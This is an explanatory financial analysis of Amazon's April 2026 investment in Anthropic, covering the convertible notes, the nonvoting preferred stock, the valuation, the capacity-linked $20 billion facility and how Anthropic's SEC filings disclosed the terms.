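# Amazon's April 2026 investment in Anthropic: the money, the milestones, the stake and the rights

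## What did Amazon and Anthropic announce in April 2026?

On 20 April 2026 Amazon announced that it was investing $5 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, and could invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon had put $8 billion into the company since 2023, so the total may reach $33 billion. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud services.

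Amazon runs an online store and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet and designs some of its own chips, including the Trainium line for AI. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $201.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. AWS sales were running at $184 billion a year and had grown by 39.3%, their fastest growth in nearly five years.

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, sells access to Claude to businesses, software developers and individual subscribers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it with five others. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for sale to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.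 At the time of the April deal, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It was still a private company and did not list on Nasdaq until 19 November 2026. For the first ten days after the announcement, two corporate blog posts were almost the only public source for the terms of the deal.

### The wording

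The two posts share a good deal of text, including the same quotations from Dario Amodei and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Both men discuss chips, infrastructure and customers but don't mention the investment. Each post describes the investment in two sentences, which differ between the posts.

Amazon wrote that it was putting in $5 billion "today" and would add "up to" another $20 billion "in the future", with the later amount "tied to certain commercial milestones". It said this was in addition to the $8 billion it had previously invested in Anthropic.

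The $5 billion carried no condition, and Amazon paid it promptly. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report filed on 30 April, lists the $5 billion as an investment already made since the end of March. The payment equaled about 3.5% of the $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities that Amazon held on 31 March.

Amazon said it may invest "up to" $20 billion "in the future", which sets a maximum but no minimum or date. Arrangements like this pay in tranches, which are instalments that the investor releases one at a time, on set dates or when set conditions are met. The investor can keep back later tranches if things go badly, and the company cannot count on a tranche until its conditions are met. Amazon described the conditions only as "commercial milestones", a phrase that appears once in its post. The summary at the top of the post includes the $20 billion but not the milestones.

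Anthropic's announcement omitted the condition on the additional $20 billion. It said Amazon was investing $5 billion "today, with up to an additional $20 billion in the future", and added, "This builds on the $8 billion Amazon has previously invested."

Amazon's quarterly report says the $20 billion becomes available in steps as Amazon delivers computing capacity under its cloud contract with Anthropic. Amazon's announcement leaves the impression that the investment and the contract have little to do with each other, because it introduces the money with the word "Separately" after several paragraphs on chips and cloud capacity. The word may just have been the writer's way of changing the subject.

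In a legal notice attached to its post, Amazon also classed statements about "planned investments" as "inherently uncertain and difficult to predict". Listed companies routinely attach such notices, so this one is weak evidence of doubt about the deal. But it means Amazon gave no public assurance that it would pay the $20 billion.

Amazon invested the earlier $8 billion in convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the quarterly report. Neither company explained in its post what form that investment had taken. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares on agreed terms instead of being repaid in cash. For example, if an investor lends $1 million on a note that converts at $10 a share, the investor receives 100,000 shares on conversion. If the shares are then worth $30 each, the holding is worth $3 million.

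### Adding up the money

The three amounts in Amazon's post make a short sum, but they were not equally certain.

| Part of the deal | Money paid by the end of April 2026 | Money promised on conditions | Headline maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier investment, 2023 to 2025 | $8 billion | none | $8 billion |
| "Today" | $5 billion | none | $5 billion |
| "In the future" | none | up to $20 billion | $20 billion |
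| Total | $13 billion | up to $20 billion | $33 billion |

Anthropic had received about 39% of the headline maximum, and the rest depended on milestones that neither company specified in its post.

News outlets reported different totals because they added up different amounts. Engadget's *Amazon will invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* and a Reuters story in The News counted only the new money, which was $5 billion unconditionally and up to $20 billion with conditions. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* gives the same total, but includes the word "more", without which a reader can easily take $25 billion for everything Amazon has ever invested. Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) gives $13 billion, which is the money paid, made up of the new $5 billion and $8 billion from earlier years. It calls this Amazon's "immediate investment",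 which is a little loose, since most of it wasn't new. Adding all three amounts gives $33 billion, a total that neither company printed.

Each of these totals is correct for what it counts, but they count different things, so comparing them can mislead. An example is comparing Amazon's "$25 billion" with another investor's total to date.

The amount paid has also risen since April. Amazon put $10 billion into Anthropic shares during the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, which took the number from Amazon's next quarterly report. That $10 billion includes the April payment and another $5 billion. It brings the total paid to $18 billion, the figure in the headline of EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

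Under the April agreement, Amazon had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, with any amount invested that way deducted from the $20 billion. If the second $5 billion was invested under this option, Amazon had invested $18 billion and could invest another $15 billion, so the ceiling stayed at $33 billion rather than rising to $38 billion.

### What the companies left out

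Between them, the two posts gave no answer on four points that an investor would normally want to know about:

- what the commercial milestones were, who had to reach them, and by when
- what type of security Amazon was getting for its money
- what percentage of Anthropic it owned, before or after the payment
- what rights came with the holding, such as votes or a seat on the board

Amazon wrote in its quarterly report that the $20 billion becomes available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", where "we" is Amazon. Before that, reporters had to guess what the "commercial milestones" were, and they guessed differently. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) calls the $20 billion an "option", which suggests that Amazon could choose whether to invest it. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon invests another $5 bn in Anthropic* describes the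 money as dependent on "the startup" meeting performance goals, which was a natural reading of "commercial milestones" but named the wrong company.

Amazon bought nonvoting preferred stock with its $5 billion. It disclosed this ten days after the announcement, in a note to its accounts. If a company is sold or wound up, holders of preferred stock are paid before holders of common stock, the company's ordinary shares. Nonvoting stock gives its holder a share in the company's value but no vote on ordinary stockholder matters, such as the election of directors.

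The percentage took much longer. As late as June, Fortune (2026) reported, Amazon did not disclose its ownership share, and outsiders worked from estimates.

Neither post gave a valuation for Anthropic as a whole, but press reports did. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) cites Anthropic for a valuation of $350 billion, "not including the new funding". Quartz (2026) reported a valuation of $380 billion. Every funding round has two valuations, which could explain the $30 billion difference. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money.

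In February 2026, investors put $30 billion into Anthropic at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion and a post-money valuation of $380 billion. They bought about 7.9% of the company ($30 billion divided by $380 billion). Bloomberg's and Quartz's valuations for Amazon's deal differ by exactly that $30 billion, so Quartz most likely used the February round's post-money valuation by mistake.

### Where the missing terms came out

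Most of what the public knows about the deal comes from documents that the two companies had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

As a listed company, Amazon files a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year, containing unaudited accounts for the quarter and explanatory notes. The report of 30 April covers the three months to 31 March, before the Anthropic deal, but Amazon described the deal in a single dense paragraph as an event after the end of the period. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), by a firm that sells tools for searching company accounts, recommends searching the whole filing for "Anthropic". The paragraph is much more informative than the announcement because it identifies the security, outlines the milestones and gives $20 billion as the maximum conditional investment.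 It is still Amazon's own summary of a contract, and Amazon chose what to include.

Anthropic had no such duty to report until it prepared to go public. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is a preliminary prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, risks and owners to potential buyers. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The first version left the price and number of shares blank, and Anthropic warned on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Companies fill in and correct an S-1 through amendments, so figures can differ between versions. Anthropic filed an amendment on 10 November, for example. Eight days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported a projection that Amazon would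 own 14.7% of the company after the listing.

Amazon's deal with Anthropic can be checked in both companies' filings, which is fairly unusual. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the amended prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. Of the eighteen business ties it counted, only four, including Amazon's, were named in both parties' filings.

An S-1 also comes with exhibits, which are copies of the underlying contracts. In principle these are the best evidence, since they contain the terms themselves rather than a company's description of them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing and found financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom among them. Anthropic removed large parts of the commercial agreements and marked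 each removal with three asterisks in square brackets.

The omissions are legal under an SEC rule, Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K. It lets a company leave out of a filed contract any information that it treats as both confidential or private and not material, which roughly means too minor to affect an investor's decision. The company initially decides for itself what qualifies. In Anthropic's case, the omissions include several prices at which notes convert into shares and the amounts of computing capacity that release Amazon's money. It seems a stretch to call those capacity amounts immaterial when up to $20 billion depends on them.

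## What did Amazon get for the $13 billion it had paid by April 2026?

Amazon got convertible notes for the $8 billion it invested between 2023 and 2025, and nonvoting preferred stock for the $5 billion it invested in April 2026. By then, some of the notes had already converted into preferred stock. The notes were the better bargain by far, because they convert at prices from Anthropic's early years. The April shares were also cheap, because Amazon paid February's price when other investors were offering more than twice as much.

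### The $8 billion in loans

Kando, a database of financial transactions, lists Amazon's initial investment as $1.25 billion, made on 25 September 2023. Amazon gave the same figure at the time and announced a further $2.75 billion in March 2024. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's annual accounts for 2025 combine the early instalments into a single total of $5.3 billion from the third quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2024, then list two more notes in 2025.

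| When Amazon lent the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | $1.25 billion |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion |
| Later in 2024 | about $1.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Total | $8.0 billion |

The $1.3 billion for later in 2024 is the $5.3 billion minus the first two instalments. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists Amazon in transactions dated 27 March and 22 November 2024, which are probably that year's two instalments. Forge lists them as sales of preferred stock, but Amazon reports only notes for those years, so the dates are more useful than the other details.

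A convertible note is debt until it converts. Its holder has a claim to repayment ahead of all stockholders, so if Anthropic had failed in 2024, Amazon would have been among the creditors. Young companies often borrow this way because they can raise money before agreeing with the investor on what the company is worth.

### How a note turns into shares

The contract for a convertible note sets the conversion price or a formula for calculating it. The note converts when an event named in the contract occurs, usually a new funding round. The company then issues shares to the lender instead of repaying the debt. Once the conversion price is fixed, the price that new investors pay affects the value of the lender's shares but not how many the lender gets.

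For a long time outsiders didn't know Amazon's conversion prices. In June, Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) described the terms as undisclosed, and several of the prices Rijo looked for in the October exhibits were blacked out. Two prices came out in November. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or about $5.05, depending on the year of the loan.

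These prices are adjusted for a September 2026 share split, which turned each Anthropic share into ten, each worth a tenth as much. Forge still lists preferred shares at their pre-split prices of $20.93 and $50.48, ten times the adjusted prices.

The higher price, $50.48, is 10% less than the $56.09 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's Series E round of March 2025. Notes often convert at a discount to the price of a funding round, so a discount clause probably produced the figure. None of the other prices on Forge's list yields $20.93 in the same way.

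For example, a $100 million note that converts at $20.93 a share entitles the lender to about 4.78 million shares, counted before the split. The table gives the shares' value at the price of each later round.

| Event | Price per share before the split | Price per share after the split | Value of the $100 million note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $56.09 | $5.61 | $268 million |
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $14.10 | $674 million |
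| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $25.91 | $1.24 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $2.81 billion |
| Nasdaq listing, November 2026 | $830 (equivalent) | $83 | $3.97 billion |

The last row uses the $83 listing price that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At the Series G price, the lender gains about $1.14 billion on a $100 million loan. At a conversion price of $50.48, the same loan buys only 1.98 million shares, worth $513 million at the Series G price, which is still about five times the loan.

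### Which notes converted, and when

Amazon converted part of its notes three times before the April deal: in the first quarter of 2025, in the third quarter of 2025 and in early 2026. Anthropic closed its Series E, F and G rounds in those same quarters. (Anyone who reads only Amazon's quarterly report of April 2026 will miss the conversion in the third quarter of 2025, because the report compares the first quarters of the two years.)

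The timing suggests that the funding rounds triggered the conversions, and two news reports offer some direct support for this. Business Insider's *Amazon's $8 billion Anthropic investment balloons to $61 billion* reports that the debt converts to equity as Anthropic raises more money. Nolan reports that Amazon told Fortune it recorded a higher value for its holding in early 2026 because of Series G and the conversion of some notes.

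Only part of the notes converted each time, probably because of a contractual cap on Amazon's stake. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, found in the final prospectus that the cap limits how many notes can convert at any moment. When Anthropic issues shares to other investors, Amazon's percentage falls and more of its notes can convert. The prospectus describes this for the period after the listing, and it is an inference that the same thing happened in the earlier rounds.

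Each time, Amazon received nonvoting preferred stock. For each round, Forge lists a main series at the price new investors paid and a smaller one at $20.93. In September 2025, for example, these were 89.2 million Series F-1 shares at $140.97 and 20.1 million Series F-2 shares at $20.93. Companies use separate series so that a note holder who paid $20.93 a share can't claim $140.97 a share if the company is wound up.

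The F-2 shares closely match Amazon's accounts, although Forge doesn't identify the holder of each series and Google also owned notes that converted. The F-2 shares represent about $420 million of notes and were worth $2.83 billion at $140.97 each, a gain of about $2.4 billion. Amazon recorded a gain of about $2.3 billion on the notes it converted that quarter.

The conversion of early 2026 can be reconstructed from Amazon's figures almost without outside help:

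- Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic rose from $14.8 billion at the end of December to $32.0 billion at the end of March, an increase of $17.2 billion.
- A higher price for the shares Amazon already held accounted for $12.3 billion of this, which leaves $4.9 billion of newly converted stock.
- Amazon recorded a gain of $4.5 billion on the conversion, so the notes had cost it about $0.4 billion.

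At the Series G price, $4.9 billion equals about 18.9 million shares. Dividing $0.4 billion by that number gives about $21 a share. The result is rough because the inputs are rounded, but it is very close to the $20.93 on Forge's list.

Most of the $8 billion had not converted to stock when Anthropic went public. Cape Fear Advisors puts the remaining principal at $6.2 billion, so only about $1.8 billion had converted by then. The remaining notes convert into a fixed 1,840,444,962 shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. At the listing, notes covering 292.8 million of these shares converted into nonvoting Class N common stock, and the rest stayed as notes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock as held primarily by strategic business partners.

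No conversion price has been published for the 2025 notes, but it may be possible to infer one from these totals. If about $2.2 billion of the remaining notes convert at $2.09 and $4.0 billion at $5.05, the result is almost exactly 1.84 billion shares. Other mixes are possible, but if this one is right, the 2025 notes also convert at one of the two early prices. Amazon would then have lent $1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025 at $50.48 a share or less, soon after outside investors had paid $140.97. That would make sense if Amazon had committed the money earlier and paid it in stages.

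### The $5 billion of Series G stock

In April 2026 Amazon bought shares outright. According to EconoTimes's summary, Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists $5 billion of Series G nonvoting preferred stock and, separately, $5 billion of Series H stock bought later that quarter. Other investors had joined the Series G round in February.

Those investors paid $259.14 a share. At that price, $5 billion buys about 19.3 million shares, or 193 million after the split. Amazon very likely paid the same price, because Anthropic told Bloomberg that the pre-money valuation was $350 billion, the same as in February. The Series G label alone doesn't quite prove it, since Forge also lists small batches of Series G stock at $20.93 and $233.22.

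Forge gives the main terms of Series G preferred stock, and nothing suggests that Amazon's nonvoting version differed in its financial terms:

- **Liquidation preference:** the amount due to holders ahead of common stock was what they had paid, $259.14 a share.
- **Conversion:** holders could swap each preferred share for one share of common stock.
- **No double claim:** in a sale, holders had to choose between getting their money back and converting to share in the proceeds.
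- **Dividend:** the rate was 6% a year, but noncumulative, so Anthropic would owe nothing for a year in which its board declared no dividend.

The preference protected Amazon if Anthropic was sold for less than roughly its February valuation. Above that price, Amazon would have done better by converting to common stock. If someone had bought all of Anthropic for $100 billion in the summer of 2026, Amazon's April shares would have brought in a little over $1 billion as common stock. With the preference, Amazon would have got its $5 billion back, provided the proceeds covered the claims of all the preferred holders, who ranked equally. The protection ended with the listing, when Amazon's preferred stock became common stock.

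### Was the April price a discount?

Bloomberg reported that by April investors were offering to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of more than $800 billion. In late May the company closed its Series H round at $965 billion. An investment of $5 billion would buy about 0.6% of the company at $800 billion and about 0.5% at $965 billion.

| Valuation | Where it comes from | Share of Anthropic for $5 billion |
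|---|---|---|
| $380 billion | Series G, after the new money | about 1.3% |
| $800 billion | investors' offers in April | about 0.6% |
| $965 billion | Series H, after the new money | about 0.5% |

Strictly speaking, Amazon's own payment raises the first valuation to $385 billion, but the answer is still 1.3%.

If the April offers were a fair measure of Anthropic's value, Amazon got stock worth about $10.5 billion for $5 billion. Anthropic's other stockholders bore the cost, because Amazon's $5 billion bought a stake about 0.7 percentage points larger than it would have at an $800 billion valuation.

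The share price is a better measure of Amazon's gain than Anthropic's valuation, because Anthropic issued more shares in the meantime. The valuation rose to about 2.5 times its February level, while the share price rose to 2.3 times. At the Series H price, less than six weeks after the announcement, $5 billion would have bought 8.5 million shares instead of 19.3 million. The shares Amazon bought in April were worth about $11.4 billion at that price.

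Amazon seems to have bought at a discount, although in April nobody had yet bought shares at $800 billion, and the last completed round, less than ten weeks old, had valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The Series H round makes it hard to dismiss the $800 billion offers as talk. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had also more than tripled since the end of 2025, so the $380 billion valuation at which Amazon bought had fallen from about 42 times run-rate revenue to less than 13 times.

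Bloomberg took the valuation as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. That is true of the investors making offers in April, but probably not of February's, who seem to have paid the same price per share as Amazon. Amazon's advantage was that it could still buy at that price in April.

Neither company has explained the price. They may have agreed on it earlier, or Anthropic may have offered it to Amazon while Series G was still open. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic sold Amazon shares from the February round rather than creating a new series. Contracts of this size can take months to negotiate, and a price fixed at the start of the talks could easily be out of date by the end. The 2025 notes would be a precedent if they do convert at the early prices.

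However, there is no public record of when the two companies agreed on the price. In the section of its annual accounts on Anthropic, Amazon reported the conversion of notes in early 2026 but no commitment to buy Series G stock. Forge doesn't list Amazon among the round's investors either. This is weak evidence against an agreement in February or earlier, but not against an informal offer or talks that began soon afterwards.

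Another possibility is that the cheap shares were part of Anthropic's payment for computing capacity. The Next Web reported that the deal secured up to 5 gigawatts for Claude. Amazon's quarterly report describes the share purchase and the amended cloud contract in consecutive sentences.

Capacity was certainly scarce later in the year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that Anthropic put its short-term computing at $5.0 billion for a single quarter. Anthropic buys this more expensive capacity when demand exceeds its long-term supply. The figure dates from the autumn, so it is only indirect evidence of how scarce capacity was for the company in April.

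The discount is a plausible size for a payment for capacity. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, EconoTimes reports, and a $5.5 billion advantage on the shares is 5% of that. A company that was turning away business for lack of chips might well accept such a surcharge. But no available document connects the share price with the capacity, and companies often sign several agreements on the same day without one being payment for another.

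The remaining explanation is bargaining power, which is closest to Bloomberg's reading. Amazon was a major supplier to Anthropic, had already lent it $8 billion and sold Claude to its own cloud customers. But many other investors were offering Anthropic cash at more than twice the price, which normally weakens any single investor's position. Amazon's leverage must have come from something the others couldn't provide, and the obvious candidate is data centers full of chips. If so, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one about computing capacity.

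The Series H purchase, made a few weeks later, after the cloud contract was signed, also counts against the idea that Amazon could set its own price. If Amazon paid $589.01 a share like the round's other new investors, it got no discount.

The price is best explained by an earlier agreement or offer, because the valuation and the class of stock both match February's round. Unless Anthropic was already bound to sell at that price, its need for computing capacity is a more convincing explanation of why it was still willing to in April. Knowing when the companies fixed the price would help to decide between these explanations. If they fixed it in February, there may have been hardly any discount at the time, but if they fixed it in April, Anthropic knowingly gave up several billion dollars, presumably for something other than cash.

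## What are the milestones, and how does the $20 billion facility work?

The milestones are deliveries of computing capacity that Amazon has to make. As Amazon delivers, parts of the $20 billion become available, and Anthropic decides whether to take them. Amazon gets convertible notes or shares for whatever it pays. By the end of June 2026, Amazon had paid Anthropic $5 billion of the $20 billion, but under a separate option that didn't depend on the milestones.

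Amazon (2026) called the arrangement a "facility" in its quarterly report of 30 April. In lending, a facility is an agreement in which one side commits to provide money up to a limit and the other takes it in parts, called draws. With an overdraft, for example, the bank sets the limit and the customer decides how much of it to use. Anthropic's limit, however, started at zero and rises only when Amazon delivers capacity.

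### From capacity to cash

The example below starts from $15 billion, which has been the ceiling since Amazon used its option. The other amounts are invented. Anything Anthropic hasn't drawn by the expiry date lapses.

| Event | Ready to draw afterwards | Still locked | Paid by Amazon so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $15 billion | $0 |
| Amazon reaches a milestone worth $3 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion | $0 |
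| Anthropic draws $2 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Amazon reaches another milestone worth $3 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion | $2 billion |
| The facility expires | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |

Amazon ends up paying $2 billion, although it delivered enough capacity to release $6 billion. Its total investment in Anthropic would then be $20 billion, below the $33 billion maximum.

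Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that it was already using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. None of the $20 billion was released at the start for those chips, so the milestones must refer to capacity that Amazon had yet to deliver. The cloud contract covers up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data center operators often describe their sites by the power they use because chips differ so much between generations.

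Anthropic expected to receive significant Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and large amounts of the newer Trainium3 later in the year. If the first milestone was small, Amazon could therefore have reached it within months of signing.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how small it was, because Anthropic redacted what Rijo calls the "capacity units" tied to Amazon's investment. These could be gigawatts, chips or a measure specific to the contract. Rijo writes in his summary of the exhibits that some of the suppliers' terms depend on "how many chips arrive", which suggests the units are chips, but he is describing several contracts at once.

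Because of this redaction, even someone who knew how much capacity AWS had delivered couldn't work out how much Anthropic was entitled to draw. If Amazon had spread the original $20 billion evenly over 5 gigawatts, each gigawatt would have released $4 billion, but the steps may be uneven, and the last one may come long before the fifth gigawatt. Anthropic could have access to all the money fairly soon if the first gigawatt released everything, but if the release ran to 5 gigawatts, a good part of the money might not become available before the facility expires.

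Amazon's summary also doesn't define what counts as a delivery. The cloud contract sets performance obligations for Amazon's chips, but Amazon mentions these separately from the facility and doesn't say whether chips that miss those targets still count towards a milestone.

### Who decides, and does Amazon have to pay?

Once Amazon has delivered enough capacity, Anthropic can draw on the released amounts "at its discretion", in Amazon's words, so Amazon can't require Anthropic to take the money.

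Amazon's wording strongly implies that it has to pay when Anthropic asks, though it doesn't say so outright. If Amazon could refuse, the discretion would be partly Amazon's. Elsewhere in the same note, Amazon is also explicit about choices it does have. It describes its $5 billion right to join later funding rounds as "an option to invest", and it reserves "sole discretion" over the timing of some further purchases of OpenAI stock.

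Amazon may still have grounds to refuse funding. Financing contracts often excuse the investor if, for example, the company is in default or has given false information. Amazon mentions no such grounds, but a summary of a few sentences would probably leave them out.

Axios was therefore half right to call the $20 billion an option, because most of it is an option that Anthropic holds. The right to make someone else buy securities from you is called a put option, and it serves mainly as insurance. If investors lost interest in AI companies in 2028, Anthropic could still raise the part of the $15 billion that Amazon's deliveries had released by then.

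This kind of insurance was worth more to Anthropic in April than it is now. The company raised $119.5 billion in November, before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The $15 billion left under the facility is about an eighth of that amount. In April, $20 billion was two-thirds of the largest round Anthropic had closed. The company may well never use the whole facility, even if Amazon delivers every chip on time.

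The terms are also odd because Amazon's funding depends on Amazon's own performance, while milestones usually protect the investor. Going by Amazon's summary, Anthropic could miss every sales target and still be able to draw the money. Amazon could in theory withhold the money by delivering late, but that would also delay its revenue from a much larger cloud contract.

The most likely reason for this design is that Anthropic's bills grow as the capacity arrives. Amazon provides cash about when Anthropic needs it to pay for the new chips, and avoids funding capacity that doesn't exist yet. Neither company has given this reason.

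### Notes before the listing, shares after it

What Amazon gets for its cash depends on when Anthropic draws it. Before a liquidity event (such as a stock market listing, which lets holders turn their shares into cash), Anthropic would have issued new convertible notes. Afterwards it issues common stock. Cape Fear Advisors calls the arrangement a "credit facility", which fits the period before the listing. Since November 2026 it has been an agreement to buy shares on demand, and Anthropic would have nothing to repay.

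The switch makes practical sense because a publicly traded company has a market price and no longer needs a note to postpone its valuation.

Amazon refers to "common stock" without naming a class. It is probably nonvoting Class N stock, because Anthropic uses that class for business partners and Amazon's other holdings convert into it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class N the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except on voting and conversion. A Class N share generally converts into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon wouldn't have to accept a lower price because its shares carry no vote.

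The price of the shares is the most important missing term. Amazon's summary gives no price or formula for draws, and Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the exhibits. The table shows how much the price could matter, using three split-adjusted prices from Anthropic's recent history, none of which is known to apply.

| Assumed price per share | Shares Amazon would get for $15 billion | Value at the $83 listing price |
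|---|---|---|
| $25.91 (Series G) | 579 million | $48 billion |
| $58.90 (Series H) | 255 million | $21.1 billion |
| $83 (listing) | 181 million | $15 billion |

If the share price for the facility was fixed in early 2026, drawing on it would be very expensive for Anthropic's other stockholders, and Anthropic would have a strong reason not to draw. If the price is the market price on the day of the draw, drawing would cost Anthropic about as much as selling shares to anyone else, perhaps less once bankers' fees are counted.

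Draws in common stock are more likely to use a market price. Switching from notes to shares at the listing would have made little sense unless the listing helped set the price. Google's option to buy Class N stock, which EconoTimes found in the S-1, also used the listing price. The low conversion prices of Amazon's older notes are evidence against this, but Amazon lent most of that money when Anthropic was much smaller.

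The ownership cap could also limit draws on the facility. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), by the financial research firm AllMind, quotes Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon wrote that draws in common stock are "subject to our ownership cap". The April version of the passage doesn't mention the cap. Amazon probably just described the contract more fully the second time, since it gave no sign of having renegotiated it.

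When Anthropic listed, the cap was already preventing most of Amazon's old notes from converting, so there may be little or no room under it for new shares. If Amazon held exactly 12% and Anthropic drew the full $15 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 1.3 billion shares to others to keep Amazon at 12%. That is more than the 1.127 billion it sold in its public offering.

Amazon could stay under the cap by selling some of its Anthropic stock, or the contract may let Anthropic issue something other than common stock once Amazon reaches the cap. Amazon's summary covers neither case. If neither option is available, the cap could limit draws more than the milestones do.

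### The $5 billion that arrived without a milestone

Amazon used $5 billion of the $20 billion announced in April to buy Series H stock, bringing its total investment to $18 billion. Amazon had presumably reached a milestone by then.

In the passage AllMind quotes from the second-quarter report, Amazon wrote that it had exercised its "option to participate in subsequent Anthropic equity financings". Amazon used the whole $5 billion option at the first opportunity, so the facility shrank to $15 billion and the maximum total stayed at $33 billion.

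Amazon had a good reason to use the option quickly, since it was the only part of the $20 billion that Amazon could invest without a request from Anthropic. At the Series H price, $5 billion bought about 85 million split-adjusted shares, which were worth about $7 billion at the listing price six months later.

When Anthropic announced Series H, it counted Amazon's $5 billion among "$15 billion of previously committed investments from hyperscalers", as AllMind quotes it. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers. Anthropic's description doesn't quite match Amazon's, because the holder of an option can let it lapse. The April agreement alone did not commit Amazon to buying any Series H stock.

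Anthropic was probably using "committed" loosely, for money that the companies had already announced, although Amazon may have promised sometime between April and the close of the round to take part. If the money had already been announced, the disclosure was useful because it showed that only $50 billion of the $65 billion round was new.

The word "available" also causes confusion. Amazon's second-quarter report put the "amount available under the facility" at $15 billion after the Series H purchase. That figure is the reduced ceiling, and Anthropic can draw only what the milestones have released, so it does not mean that Anthropic was free to draw $15 billion in July. EconoTimes repeated the figure as money left available. The investment app INDmoney was more careful in September, writing that the money "may become available as compute milestones are met".

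It is also unclear which milestones the $5 billion was deducted from. Suppose the original plan had four milestones, each releasing $5 billion. If Amazon takes the deduction from the first, Anthropic can't draw anything until the second. If Amazon takes it from the last, Anthropic gets its money earlier and the final milestone releases nothing. With an expiry date on the facility, the earlier money is worth more to Anthropic. The two companies presumably settled this in the contract, but Amazon left it out of its summary.

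### Was "commercial milestones" a fair description?

Amazon can defend the phrase "commercial milestones" only on the ground that it calls its cloud contract with Anthropic a "commercial arrangement" in its accounts, and the milestones are steps in carrying out that contract. The phrase may have seemed an accurate short name to a lawyer who had just drafted the agreement.

Most people would take the phrase to mean a business result that Anthropic had to achieve, such as a level of revenue or a number of customers. It would have suited Google's funding for Anthropic much better, because that funding does depend partly on revenue targets.

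Amazon's post also wrongly tied the whole $20 billion to milestones, since Amazon could invest $5 billion of it at will. Amazon paid that $5 billion less than six weeks later without having to show that any milestone had been met. The amount that depended on milestones was $15 billion to $20 billion, depending on whether Amazon used its option.

The description was poor, though not strictly false for most of the money. It made the deal look like a bet on Anthropic's sales, with Amazon free to withdraw if they disappointed. It would have been clearer, and hardly longer, to say that Anthropic could call on Amazon for more money as Amazon delivered more computing capacity.

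### When the facility ends

The facility expires 30 months after a liquidity event, and Amazon's first example of such an event is an initial public offering by Anthropic. The contract's full definition could in principle exclude some listings, perhaps very small ones. It is hard to imagine it excluding Anthropic's, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* as the largest on record.

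The exact date depends on which step of the listing counts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the offering the next day. Thirty months from those dates is 19 or 20 May 2029.

Amazon mentions no other end date. If Anthropic had stayed private, the facility would apparently have remained open indefinitely, or until a date Amazon didn't disclose. Because of the listing, it will close about 37 months after the April announcement. Anthropic's spending commitment to AWS runs almost seven years longer, until April 2036, and capacity that Amazon delivers after the facility closes will release no money.

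An expiry date like this normally ends only the right to draw. Amazon would keep any shares it had already bought, and Anthropic wouldn't have to buy them back.

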